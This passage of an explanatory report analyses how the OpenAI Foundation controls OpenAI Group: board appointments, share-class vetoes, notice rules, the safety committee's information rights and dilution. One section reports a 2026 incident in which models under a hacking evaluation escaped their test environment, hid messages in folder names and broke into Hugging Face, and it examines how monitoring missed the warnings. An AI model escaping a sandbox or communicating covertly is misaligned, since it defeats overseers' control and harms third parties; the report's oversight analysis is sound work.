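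Under the new rule, a majority of the Foundation's board can want a decision that the company's board will not make. Suppose that four of those eight directors want Altman to go, and that the Foundation's two other directors, who do not sit on the company's board, agree. They would have six of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board, and in November 2023 a majority of the nonprofit's board was enough to dismiss Altman. Now the four who sit on the company's board would be two votes short there. The Foundation would first have to replace at least two of the directors who support Altman, then wait for the company's board to vote. It could choose people who seemed likely to favor dismissal, but it could not order them to vote that way, because they would owe their own duties to OpenAI Group.

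The Foundation could act alone to remove Altman from OpenAI Group's board. Altman would lose a vote there but would still be chief executive.

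## October 2025: the Foundation's vetoes over new share classes and changes to the certificate

Without a veto, OpenAI Group could undercut the Foundation's power to choose directors by creating a rival class of voting shares or rewriting the certificate. Article IV.2(c) of the certificate therefore bars OpenAI Group from taking six actions without the Foundation's prior written approval. Paragraph 7 of the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) lists the same six actions, mostly in the certificate's words.

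These consent rights let the Foundation veto the company's proposals but not compel the company to act. Because the company needs the Foundation's written approval before it acts, the Foundation can block an action by not answering.

### What each veto blocks

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval to issue more Class N stock. It therefore cannot dilute the Foundation's hold on the class the way Insituform's directors diluted the receivers' hold on theirs.

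OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's approval to issue or create any other stock that votes on directors, or to give that vote to existing shares that lack it. Without this veto, a new class could elect enough extra directors to outnumber the Foundation's, as Class Y could have done at Millbrook. Some Class B stock is exempt from the veto.

The Foundation can veto amendments to the certificate or the bylaws, but only those that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" it as the holder of the Class N stock. An amendment that let OpenAI Group buy the stock back at a fixed price would clearly qualify. A bylaw that allowed changes to the board only at the annual meeting would be a less clear case. Its terms would apply equally to all stockholders, but the Foundation can now replace a director on any day of the year, so it could argue that the bylaw hurts it most. The company could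 argue the opposite. If the same change were in the certificate, Delaware's default class vote might help the Foundation, since that rule requires only that a change be adverse to the class.

The amendment veto protects the Class N stock, but a rule can make the directors less useful to the Foundation without changing that stock. For example, the October 2025 bylaw on dismissing the chief executive requires the votes of two thirds of the nonemployee directors. A similar bylaw today would probably not need the Foundation's approval.

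Under a separate veto, OpenAI Group may not agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets without the Foundation's approval. "Deemed Liquidation Event" is a term from venture capital contracts, where it usually means a merger or sale that transfers control of a company or nearly all its assets. The veto applies both when the company signs an agreement and when it completes the deal, so the board cannot seek approval only after signing, when backing out would be costly.

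The Foundation has a separate veto over changes to any provision of Article III, the part of the certificate that sets out the mission. Article III also contains the mission-only rule for safety and security issues and shields directors from liability for following that rule.

The remaining veto covers changes to the company's "Corporate Governance Guidelines". Such guidelines are a board's written rules for its own work, typically on subjects such as committees and director independence. Most boards can change theirs without outside approval, but OpenAI Group's board needs the Foundation's consent.

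According to Not For Private Gain (2026), there was no public sign by September 2026 that OpenAI Group had taken any of the six actions without approval, and the company had not amended its certificate. Not For Private Gain wants the Foundation to publish its written approval if a stock market listing involves any of these actions.

### Whether investors could challenge a refusal

Suppose a larger company offers to buy OpenAI Group for twice its current value. The investors want to accept, but the Foundation refuses. The investors might sue, because Delaware law can impose duties on a controlling stockholder that blocks a decision.

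Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, doubt that such duties would constrain the Foundation much. Outside safety matters, the Foundation might have to weigh the mission against the interests of stockholders and others the company affects, but neither the Delaware statute nor any court has settled how much weight each interest deserves. The test for a PBC's directors is very easy to pass, because an informed and disinterested decision fails only if no person of sound judgment would approve it. While OpenAI Group remains unlisted, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. On safety matters only the mission counts, so investors would have even weaker grounds for a challenge.

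Fried and Reiter see this as a danger, because people who answer to no one can harm both the investors and the mission. They note that Anthropic reduced the risk by letting a supermajority of stockholders remove the guardians of its mission. OpenAI's investors have no such power. Not For Private Gain, whose concern is that the Foundation has too little power, nevertheless described the consent rights as "robust". Critics with opposite complaints agree that the Foundation has strong rights against outsiders. The weaker points are in the exceptions and in the Foundation's own choices.

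### Five ways to lose control

| Route | Safeguard | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A new class of voting stock | The Foundation must approve new stock that votes on directors. | OpenAI Group may issue Class B stock in acquisitions, and authorize more of it, without approval. |
| An amendment | The Foundation must approve changes that fall hardest on the Class N holder. | A change may burden all stockholders alike, or weaken the directors and leave the stock alone. |
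| A merger | The Foundation must approve a deal that counts as a Deemed Liquidation Event, and any merger that changes Class N rights for the worse. | When OpenAI Group is the buyer, the deal may need no approval. |
| A transfer to a subsidiary or joint venture | The Foundation must approve a sale of material assets. | A transfer inside the group may not be a sale, and the subsidiary can issue its own shares. |
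| The Foundation gives up or transfers its Class N stock | Only the Foundation's board can decide, and its directors must serve the mission. | Nobody outside the Foundation has a veto. |

The Foundation is better protected against changes made through a merger than Insituform's receivers were. Delaware law treats mergers and amendments as separate procedures with their own voting rules, so a veto that mentioned only amendments might not stop a merger that rewrote the certificate. OpenAI Group's certificate covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". Insituform's receivers needed a judge to stop their merger, but the Foundation could refuse its approval before the company signed anything.

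Transfers of assets are harder for the Foundation to control. The veto over sales applies to OpenAI Group and its subsidiaries "taken as a whole", so moving a product from the parent company to a wholly owned subsidiary would not count as a sale. The subsidiary could then sell new shares to outsiders, and the veto over voting stock would not apply because it covers only OpenAI Group's own stock.

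At Millbrook Ferries, the directors might move the six best boats into a new subsidiary, Millbrook Coastal, which then sells shares to investors until they own 60% of it. The charity would still elect all five of Millbrook's directors, but the investors would choose the people who run those boats.

The Foundation could argue that the two steps amount to a sale of material assets, and a court might agree if the company had planned them together. The Foundation would have a weaker case if OpenAI Group put one product into a joint venture and argued that the product was not material to the group. A series of such deals could move much of the business out of the Foundation's reach. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee might also lose oversight of that business, since its oversight extends to the company's "controlled affiliates" and OpenAI Group might not control the joint venture.

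Licensing is another way to share control of technology without selling it. Under the terms OpenAI announced with the recapitalization, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, even if OpenAI develops AGI, and can commercialize AGI independently. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tyler Whitmer found it hard to see how OpenAI could ensure AGI is safe while licensing it to an organization it does not control.

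Fried and Reiter recount a similar case at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. The next year Unilever defeated that decision without replacing any directors, by giving the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently.

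OpenAI's investors are in a weaker position than Unilever, which had kept control of Ben & Jerry's operations and finances. They cannot transfer OpenAI Group's assets themselves. The company's board would have to authorize a large transfer, and the Foundation appoints that board. The risk is greatest if the directors want the transfer, because the Foundation would have to notice the plan in time to replace them.

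### Could Class B stock outvote the Foundation?

The Class B exception allows OpenAI Group to do two things without the Foundation's approval. It may issue Class B shares "in connection with any acquisition transaction or similar transaction", for instance to pay the owners of a company it is buying. It may also authorize additional Class B shares for any purpose, which raises the maximum it can issue. Issuing them for cash outside an acquisition would still need the Foundation's approval, though the meaning of "similar transaction" is open to some dispute.

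Class B stock almost certainly carries votes on directors, because the veto covers only stock with such votes and the exception would otherwise be pointless. The California agreement does not give the number of votes per share. At first sight that number seems crucial, because if OpenAI Group made enough acquisitions, the new Class B holders might outvote the Foundation.

A different provision, Article IV.2(b)(i), prevents this. Fried and Reiter report that it gives the Foundation a majority of the voting power in director elections as long as the Foundation owns one Class N share. The size of the other classes does not matter. If OpenAI Group issued 17.87 billion Class B shares, which is all but one share of the authorized common stock, and each carried one vote, the Class N stock would have to carry more than 17.87 billion votes. If each Class B share carried ten votes, the Class N total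 would have to rise tenfold.

A majority of the votes is enough to fill every board seat under ordinary voting rules. Cumulative voting could give a minority some seats, but a Delaware company has it only if its certificate provides for it, and such a provision would be hard to reconcile with the Foundation's "sole power" to appoint directors. The certificate seems to create that power by guaranteeing the Foundation a majority, so that other stockholders can vote but cannot win. The Foundation could plainly veto an amendment ending that guarantee. While the guarantee stands, no amount of Class B stock should deprive the Foundation of its power to appoint the board.

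Class B could matter more in the vote to *remove* directors. Fried and Reiter say the rule requires two thirds of the voting power of the shares that the Foundation does not hold. Rob Wiblin's account agrees, but Not For Private Gain's has the Foundation's 26% voting too. Fried and Reiter's reading is more likely to be right because their wording is more specific.

Suppose there are 100 shares with one vote each, and the Foundation holds 26. Removing a director takes two thirds of the other 74 votes, which is 50. OpenAI Group then buys a start-up and pays its founder with 16 Class B shares, which also count in removal votes. Removal now takes 60 of the 90 votes outside the Foundation. If the founder votes for removal, it needs only 44 other votes instead of 50. An acquisition could therefore help one side reach two thirds, and the Foundation would have no veto over the new shares.

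The yearly cap on removals would still limit the damage. Fried and Reiter think the removal power has "little bite" anyway, because holders of two thirds of the other shares must agree and the Foundation can immediately replace anyone they remove.

### Giving up the Class N stock

The Foundation has the power to appoint directors and all six vetoes only while it holds Class N stock. If it gave up that stock, it would keep only its minority stake of ordinary shares.

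Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the stock. OpenAI Group cannot force the Foundation to sell, whereas Giant Food's directors could vote to buy back the special share for $10. But the agreement does not require a special majority of the Foundation's board. If the bylaws keep Delaware's defaults, four directors at a meeting of six could give up the stock. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so some of those voting would also have duties to OpenAI Group.

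OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have left the nonprofit with ordinary shares and no control. Money was part of the reason for the restructuring, and according to Fried and Reiter, SoftBank had made new funding conditional on replacing the capped-profit company. A future investor could ask the Foundation to give up its Class N stock too, and its directors might agree if they persuaded themselves that OpenAI could not pursue its mission without the money.

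The directors would have to be able to defend that conclusion. Paragraph 5 of the agreement requires them to act in support of the mission, and paragraph 6 requires the Foundation to carry out its charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued in 2025 that OpenAI should be held to the plain text of its founding documents, which put ensuring that AGI benefits humanity ahead of any wish to build it. The same argument would apply to a surrender. Even if the Foundation received a large payment, the directors would have to explain why the money served the mission better than the power to choose the company's board.

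Fried and Reiter describe the guaranteed majority as depending on the *Foundation* owning a Class N share, so the guarantee might end if the Foundation transferred the stock to someone else. The promises in paragraphs 2 and 7 of the California agreement also depend on the Foundation's ownership, so a transfer would end them even if the new owner were another charity.

After a surrender, the other stockholders with a vote on directors, including holders of Class B, would probably elect OpenAI Group's board. Their votes, which could not change an election while the Foundation held its stock, could then decide the outcome. If OpenAI Group had already paid for several acquisitions with Class B shares, the sellers might have a large say in choosing the next board, even though the Foundation had never approved those shares.

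### Twenty-one days' notice

The California Attorney General must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, an amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a headquarters move out of California. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to the same notice for all of these except the headquarters move.

The list does not include a surrender of the Class N stock. A surrender would require no amendment, and it would be the Foundation's own act, whereas the notice rule is worded in terms of the Foundation "consenting" to something. The better reading is that notice would still be required, because a surrender would end the Foundation's control of the company and so would almost certainly be a change of control. A transfer to an organization that the Foundation controlled is a less clear case, since the same people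 might remain in charge.

The notice rule also covers fewer actions than the vetoes do. The Foundation could approve a sale of material assets without notifying either attorney general, as long as control of OpenAI Group did not change. The company could issue Class B shares for an acquisition without the Foundation's consent, so the Foundation would have no consent to report.

The rule's purpose, as Wiblin put it, is to warn the attorneys general so that they can go to court. Even when it applies, it does not let an attorney general forbid the transaction. Fried and Reiter write that the nonprofit needed both offices' approval to give up control in 2025, but the California agreement contains no such approval right for the future.

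Suppose the Foundation plans to give up its Class N stock and emails its notice at 6 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027. Because the office receives it after 5 p.m., it counts as filed on Monday 8 March, and the Foundation may not act before 29 March. The notice must also contain all the material facts. If it leaves out a side agreement with an investor, it does not count as filed. If the Foundation then supplies a complete notice on 22 March, it may not act before 12 April.

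During those weeks the attorney general could demand more information, which the Foundation must provide promptly, and could hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The attorney general could also negotiate. OpenAI changed its plans in 2025 after discussions with the two attorneys general. An open threat of a lawsuit might be enough to make investors wait.

If talks failed, the attorney general could ask a judge to stop the transaction. OpenAI has accepted that the Superior Court in San Francisco will hear disputes under the agreement. The state could argue that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duty to the mission or giving up a charitable asset for too little. The Foundation would reply that the agreement expressly leaves the decision to its board. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could bring her own case. She said after the recapitalization that her office was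 "not shy to go into the courtroom".

Three weeks is enough time to prepare a request for an emergency order, but not to complete a full review. Jennings's review of the recapitalization took more than a year. A judge might grant a temporary order to allow time for a similar review, but the attorneys general cannot extend the period themselves once they have a complete notice.

If neither office acted, the Foundation could go ahead when the period ended. California's attorney general could still sue afterwards, because the agreement reserves all of the office's rights. But by then OpenAI Group might have a new board, and investors might have paid billions of dollars believing that the Foundation no longer controlled the company. A court would find it much harder to undo those changes than to block a transaction that had not yet closed.

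## October 2025 to 2026: what the Foundation is entitled to know about the company

OpenAI Group has to ask the Foundation before taking an action the Foundation can veto, so the Foundation learns of those plans automatically, but its power to replace directors does not require the company to tell it anything. If the company's board planned a joint venture that it believed needed no approval, the board would have no reason to tell the Foundation, and the Foundation could not replace directors over a plan it had not heard of.

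The directors who sit on both boards would know about the plan, but they might have voted for it themselves. The agreements with California and Delaware also give information rights to the chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), Zico Kolter, who has no vote on OpenAI Group's board.

### The observer's seat

Under paragraph 10 of the agreement with the California Attorney General, the SSC's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on OpenAI Group's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. The company must also send the chair everything it regularly shares with its directors, plus anything else it shares with them about AI safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice secured the same rights.

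Suppose the directors receive a monthly financial report, a one-off memo about a security breach and another about the chief executive's private investments. The chair must receive the financial report because it is regular, and the breach memo because it concerns security. The chair has no clear right to the investments memo, though it might be the most useful of the three to the Foundation in deciding whether to replace directors. The chair could still attend the meeting where the directors discussed it.

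Start-ups often let large investors send observers to board meetings, but the board can usually ask them to leave while it takes legal advice. The California agreement grants "full observation rights" and contains no such exception. It also has no rule on whether the chair may pass the company's papers to the rest of the Foundation's board. The chair's duties as a Foundation director are a reason to share anything relevant to replacing an OpenAI Group director, but OpenAI Group might expect an observer to keep its papers confidential.

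A more serious limit is that the chair, as an observer, receives only what the directors receive. If employees do not tell their managers about a problem, or the managers do not tell the board, the chair does not learn about it.

In September 2026 the company's board gained a second observer, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the Foundation's board and the SSC, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The California agreement guarantees an observer's seat only to the SSC's chair, so OpenAI could withdraw the second seat, which it promised on its structure page, without breaching that agreement.

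### Access to staff, research and models

Paragraph 13 of the California agreement requires a contract called the Support and Services Agreement. This contract requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, without charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs to support its mission. These include the company's advanced research, AI models and employees' time. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the contract without the Foundation's written consent.

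This right gives more access to the company than the observer's seat, because it does not depend on what managers choose to tell the board. The SSC could ask an engineer to explain a failed safety test, or ask to try an unreleased model itself. Any access to research and intellectual property must preserve their value, so the company could insist on precautions, such as showing the committee a document in a secure room and refusing to send a copy.

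OpenAI Group could also argue that the contract covers help with the Foundation's charitable programs, not inquiries into the company. The Foundation would have a good answer, because paragraph 13 ties the support to its mission, and overseeing the company is part of how it pursues that mission. The Foundation's board would also make the final decision about what it needed. The harder problem is that someone at the Foundation has to know a test failed before asking about it.

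### What an ordinary stockholder could find out

The Foundation owns stock, so it also has the inspection right that section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives stockholders. To use it, a stockholder must send the company a written demand under oath that states a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

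Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. A stockholder must now describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The statute also now lists the records a stockholder can normally see, including the minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials directors received in connection with their decisions, and the last three years' annual financial statements. The list does not include employees' emails, which courts had sometimes ordered companies to hand over. If the company has kept proper minutes and other formal records, a stockholder who wants more must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary.

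Suppose one of Millbrook's ferries nearly sinks in March. The chief engineer emails a manager that the hull is unsafe, and in April the board discusses the accident using a two-page summary that leaves out the warning. An ordinary stockholder who suspected a cover-up could demand the minutes and the summary, but might wait months if the company fought the demand in court. A charity with an observer like the SSC's chair would receive the summary in April and hear the discussion. Neither the stockholder nor the charity would see the email, but a contract like the Support and Services Agreement would let the charity ask to speak to the engineer.

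The Foundation's rights to information are therefore much better than an ordinary stockholder's, mainly because they are continuous and it does not have to justify each request to a judge. But an observer still has fewer such rights than a director. Section 220 gives directors a separate right to examine a company's records for purposes related to their position, and Kolter cannot use it at OpenAI Group because he is not a director there.

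### The contracts OpenAI has not published

As of September 2026, OpenAI had still not published the Support and Services Agreement, and little was known about what the company had provided under it, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had also not published the contract that is supposed to give the SSC the right to approve the company's safety and security actions, and Not For Private Gain could not confirm that this right remained in place.

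A third missing document is the Foundation board's resolution of 15 September 2024, which sets out the SSC's authority. The California agreement quotes one phrase from it, which gives the committee the job of "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security processes in "model development and deployment".

California's attorney general knows more than the public because the Foundation agreed to give the attorney general the approval contract and any material amendments to it. The agreement does not require the Foundation to do the same for the Support and Services Agreement.

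Without seeing the approval contract, outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" action. That definition determines when the company must go to the committee and when the committee must find things out for itself. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose the contract's wording in the company's first annual report on its mission. The state agreements require this report, but it had not appeared when the group wrote.

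### How the committee delayed releases

The SSC has the most leverage over information when the company wants to release a model. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that when the committee became an independent oversight committee of the nonprofit's board in September 2024, it gained the authority to delay launches over safety concerns.

Kolter described how this works when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that besides its two formal requests for a delay, the committee had "many other times" asked for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests also ended up delaying models. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, adds that Kolter reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

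The committee can delay a release by asking a question, because it cannot finish its review until it has the answer. The company wants to launch, so it has a strong reason to reply. The committee needs to know which data it wants to see, but it does not need to know in advance what is wrong with a model.

This is the best public evidence that the Foundation's oversight has any practical effect, but it comes from the committee's own chair, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or why. Some of the delays may predate the recapitalization. Outsiders also cannot infer the committee's work from reported delays. For example, when OpenAI postponed a new model in September 2026, it attributed the decision to security concerns its researchers had raised, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

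### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face break-in

Internal testing is a harder case, because the company can run a test without planning to release anything. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including a research prototype it never intended to release. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

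OpenAI employees had seen warning signs for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and had seen an agent (a model working on a task by itself) using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents' activity crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the models broke into Hugging Face within a week.

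OpenAI did not connect its own models to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. The next day OpenAI disclosed its involvement in a post on its website. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on the new security controls it had introduced during the investigation. A few days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was also overseeing the company's review of the incident.

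The committee therefore knew about the break-in by roughly the time the public did. It is still unclear whether it knew about any of the earlier warnings. OpenAI's later accounts describe the committee's oversight in general terms and don't give the date it was first told about the problem. In September, Not For Private Gain, which had studied those accounts, still did not know whether the committee had played any part in the events before the break-in. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the TechCrunch report (2026), Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by then, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its approach to safety. OpenAI does not appear to have clarified since then what the committee knew or did before the break-in.

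Kolter's observer seat probably would not have helped before July. OpenAI wrote that even the leaders who handled the server crash did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communications. The company's directors probably did not know either, and Kolter was entitled only to what the directors received. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published what its directors knew.

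The approval right might have helped, because the SSC's authority covers the development of models as well as their release. The decision to resume testing on 7 July could therefore have counted as a safety and security action that needed the SSC's approval. But this depends on the contract, which is unpublished. If it covers only releases, the company could resume the tests without asking anyone at the Foundation.

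OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a test. The technical report's outline of the new procedure covers how severe an incident is, which teams must respond and who may make decisions, but it has no rule for when staff must tell the SSC. Such a rule would be easy to add, and without it the committee still depends on company managers to decide which incidents deserve its attention.

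California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may obtain a fuller answer. He opened an investigation into the break-in, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting.

### A committee with no known staff

The committee's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the ones it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. It could have afforded oversight staff, since it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

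Staff matter because much of what the committee needs to know is technical and would take time to find. The technical report describes agents hiding messages in folder names. A director who reads a briefing before a meeting is unlikely to discover something like that, or to notice that the briefing leaves it out.

OpenAI has not directly answered this complaint in public. The closest it came to a reply was earlier, at the trial in May, when a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, and said the company "is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this description ignores the oversight role the Foundation accepted in the state agreements. But Taylor was answering a question about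 research, and a committee can oversee safety work without doing any itself.

A better defense is that the committee can borrow the company's experts under the Support and Services Agreement. They know the systems, which outsiders would take months to learn. But these experts may have to judge decisions made by their own managers, who also control their pay and promotion.

Christiano's appointment, announced on 9 September, gave the committee another technical expert. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) called the committee's role "important and challenging" and hoped to provide "expertise and assistance". That expertise should help the committee ask better questions, but as a director rather than an employee, Christiano cannot follow up on the answers every day.

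In November OpenAI began letting four outside organizations, including the evaluation group METR, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If the SSC receives their findings unfiltered, it will have information from people who do not work for OpenAI's managers.

Employees can also write to the committee directly. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other OpenAI oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They give one side of a dispute, but two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and the committee has few other ways to hear about problems that managers have missed or played down.

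## October 2025 to 2026: the Foundation's economic stake and what dilution does to its control

The Class N stock gives the Foundation its power to appoint directors, but the Foundation's wealth is in its ordinary shares. When the recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

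These figures imply a value of $500 billion for the whole company, and they probably include some shares that had not yet been issued. A joint statement by Microsoft and OpenAI, quoted by Sherwood News, gives Microsoft's percentage on an "as-converted diluted basis". This basis treats preferred shares as already converted to common stock, and it usually includes shares promised to employees, who cannot vote them until they receive them. The three stakes add up to 100%, so the Foundation's 26% is probably on the same basis, and its share of the actual votes may have been a little higher.

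Critics dispute whether a 26% stake was fair compensation for the nonprofit. Under the old structure, all profits above the investors' caps belonged to the nonprofit. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion by giving up that right. He had argued earlier that a fair exchange would have left it with over half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Such estimates depend heavily on how likely enormous profits are, which is very uncertain.

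OpenAI points out that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Aguilar and Bracy object that no independent appraiser confirmed the nonprofit had received fair value. They argue that a court or regulator could still require OpenAI to transfer more equity to the nonprofit.

### The warrant

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy shares at a price set in advance. It receives shares under the warrant only if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires, 15 years after the recapitalization. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation receives.

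Suppose Millbrook's shares cost $10 and the charity holds a warrant to buy 20 of them for $100 each in 15 years. If the price is then $90, the warrant is worthless. If the price is $200, the charity can pay $2,000 for shares worth $4,000, or Millbrook can give the charity its $2,000 gain as ten free shares. At $400, the gain is $6,000, or 15 free shares. OpenAI's description of the Foundation's warrant fits the free-share method, but the company has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

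At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to its 2025 tax filing. The New York Times obtained the filing and is quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are almost certainly the warrant, since OpenAI has announced no others and the Chinese technology site IT Home describes them as warrants. If so, the warrant made up about a sixth of the total, although it carries no votes unless it turns into shares.

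### The March 2026 round

OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft had restricted its ability to raise capital, and their October 2025 agreement lifted that restriction, Fortune reported. On 31 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a funding round of $122 billion in "committed capital" at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. A post-money valuation includes the new investment, so the existing shares were worth $730 billion. If the whole $122 billion bought new shares, and the Foundation received none of them, the arithmetic is:

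- New investors' share: $122 billion ÷ $852 billion = 14.3%
- Foundation's share: 26% × ($730 billion ÷ $852 billion) = 22.3%

The round would reduce the Foundation's stake from 26% to 22.3%, but the stake would still be worth about $190 billion because the company's valuation would rise from $730 billion to $852 billion. To stay at 26%, the Foundation would have had to buy about $32 billion of the new shares, but the nonprofit had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

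Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If Amazon has not yet paid that part or received shares for it, the Foundation's stake would be about 23.2%. Shares that OpenAI Group has issued to employees or used to buy other companies could have reduced it further.

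Published valuations of the Foundation's stake are consistent with some dilution. Vox put the stake at about $180 billion, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion. At the March valuation, those amounts would be about 21% and 23.5% of the company, while an undiluted 26% stake would be worth $222 billion. But both are round dollar figures, not share counts.

OpenAI has not published the Foundation's current percentage stake. Its structure page gives only the stakes at closing, and its March announcement has no ownership breakdown. OpenAI has submitted an S-1, the registration document for a stock market listing, but did so confidentially (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The best estimate of the Foundation's current stake is about 22% or 23%.

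The share price is also far from the warrant's target, which requires a rise of more than 900%. Between October and March, the price rose by about 46%, assuming the company issued few shares outside the round. OpenAI Group's total valuation rose by 70%, from $500 billion to $852 billion, but part of that increase was the new money raised in the round.

### What dilution does to the Foundation's votes

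Dilution does not affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors. Paragraph 2 of the agreement with the California Attorney General ties that power to the Class N stock and sets no minimum for the Foundation's ordinary stake, so the Foundation could still choose the whole board if that stake fell to 10% or to zero.

The Foundation's ordinary shares may help it stop other stockholders from removing a director, which takes a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain says these shares count in that vote and notes that dilution could weaken this defense. If the Foundation holds a fraction *s* of all the votes and opposes the removal, the other holders need (2/3) ÷ (1 − *s*) of their own votes in favor.

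| Foundation's share of the votes | Support needed among other holders | Extra votes the Foundation needs to block a removal |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 90% | just over 7% of the total |
| 22.3% | 86% | just over 11% |
| 10% | 74% | just over 23% |
| 0% | 67% | just over 33% |

If the Foundation held more than a third of the votes, it could block every removal by itself. It has never held that many under the new structure, and the March round may have moved it further from that threshold. Reducing its stake to 10% would take much more investment. Five more rounds, each as large as March's relative to the company's value, would lower it from 22.3% to about 10.3%.

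However, this table probably relies on the wrong reading of the certificate. Fried and Reiter's likelier reading excludes the Foundation's votes, so the other holders need 67% of the remaining votes no matter how much the Foundation owns, and dilution cannot weaken its defense.

On Fried and Reiter's reading, dilution could still matter because it changes which other holders can block a removal. At closing, Microsoft had 27 of the 74 percentage points held outside the Foundation, or about 36%. If every share carried one vote, Microsoft could have blocked any director's removal by itself. If all the money raised in March bought new voting shares and Microsoft bought none, its portion of the non-Foundation votes fell to about 30%, too little to block a removal alone. Microsoft did take part in the round, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion, so even if Microsoft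 had bought all the rest, it would have ended up with less than 32%. To protect a director, the Foundation would now need the support of a second large investor as well as Microsoft.

These calculations assume that the new shares can vote on directors. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue such shares, except Class B stock for acquisitions. OpenAI has not said whether the March investors received shares without that vote or shares that required the Foundation's approval. Under Delaware's default rule, shares that cannot vote in director elections do not count in removal votes either, so issuing them would reduce the Foundation's economic stake without reducing its share of the removal vote.

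The Foundation can therefore prevent most dilution of its voting power. But investors offering tens of billions of dollars may insist on voting rights, and OpenAI Group could lose the investment if the Foundation refuses.

### Control without a stake

The Foundation could also sell its entire economic stake and keep its power over the company's board. The California agreement does not list a sale of ordinary shares among the events that require 21 days' notice. The Foundation's directors would still have to show that the sale served the mission, which would normally mean getting a good price.

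The Foundation has a reason to sell at least some shares, because it cannot pay medical researchers with OpenAI stock as easily as with cash. When the recapitalization closed, Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and AI resilience, meaning protection against AI's risks. The Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025, but by December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT Home.

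A sale would also change the Foundation's incentives when it oversees safety. Suppose the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stops the release of a model and OpenAI Group's share price falls by 5%. A $190 billion stake would lose $9.5 billion, more than nine times the grants the Foundation approved in those eight months. A director could sincerely see that loss as money taken from research on diseases, and hesitate to stop the release. If the Foundation had sold its shares and invested the proceeds elsewhere, the decision would cost it very little.

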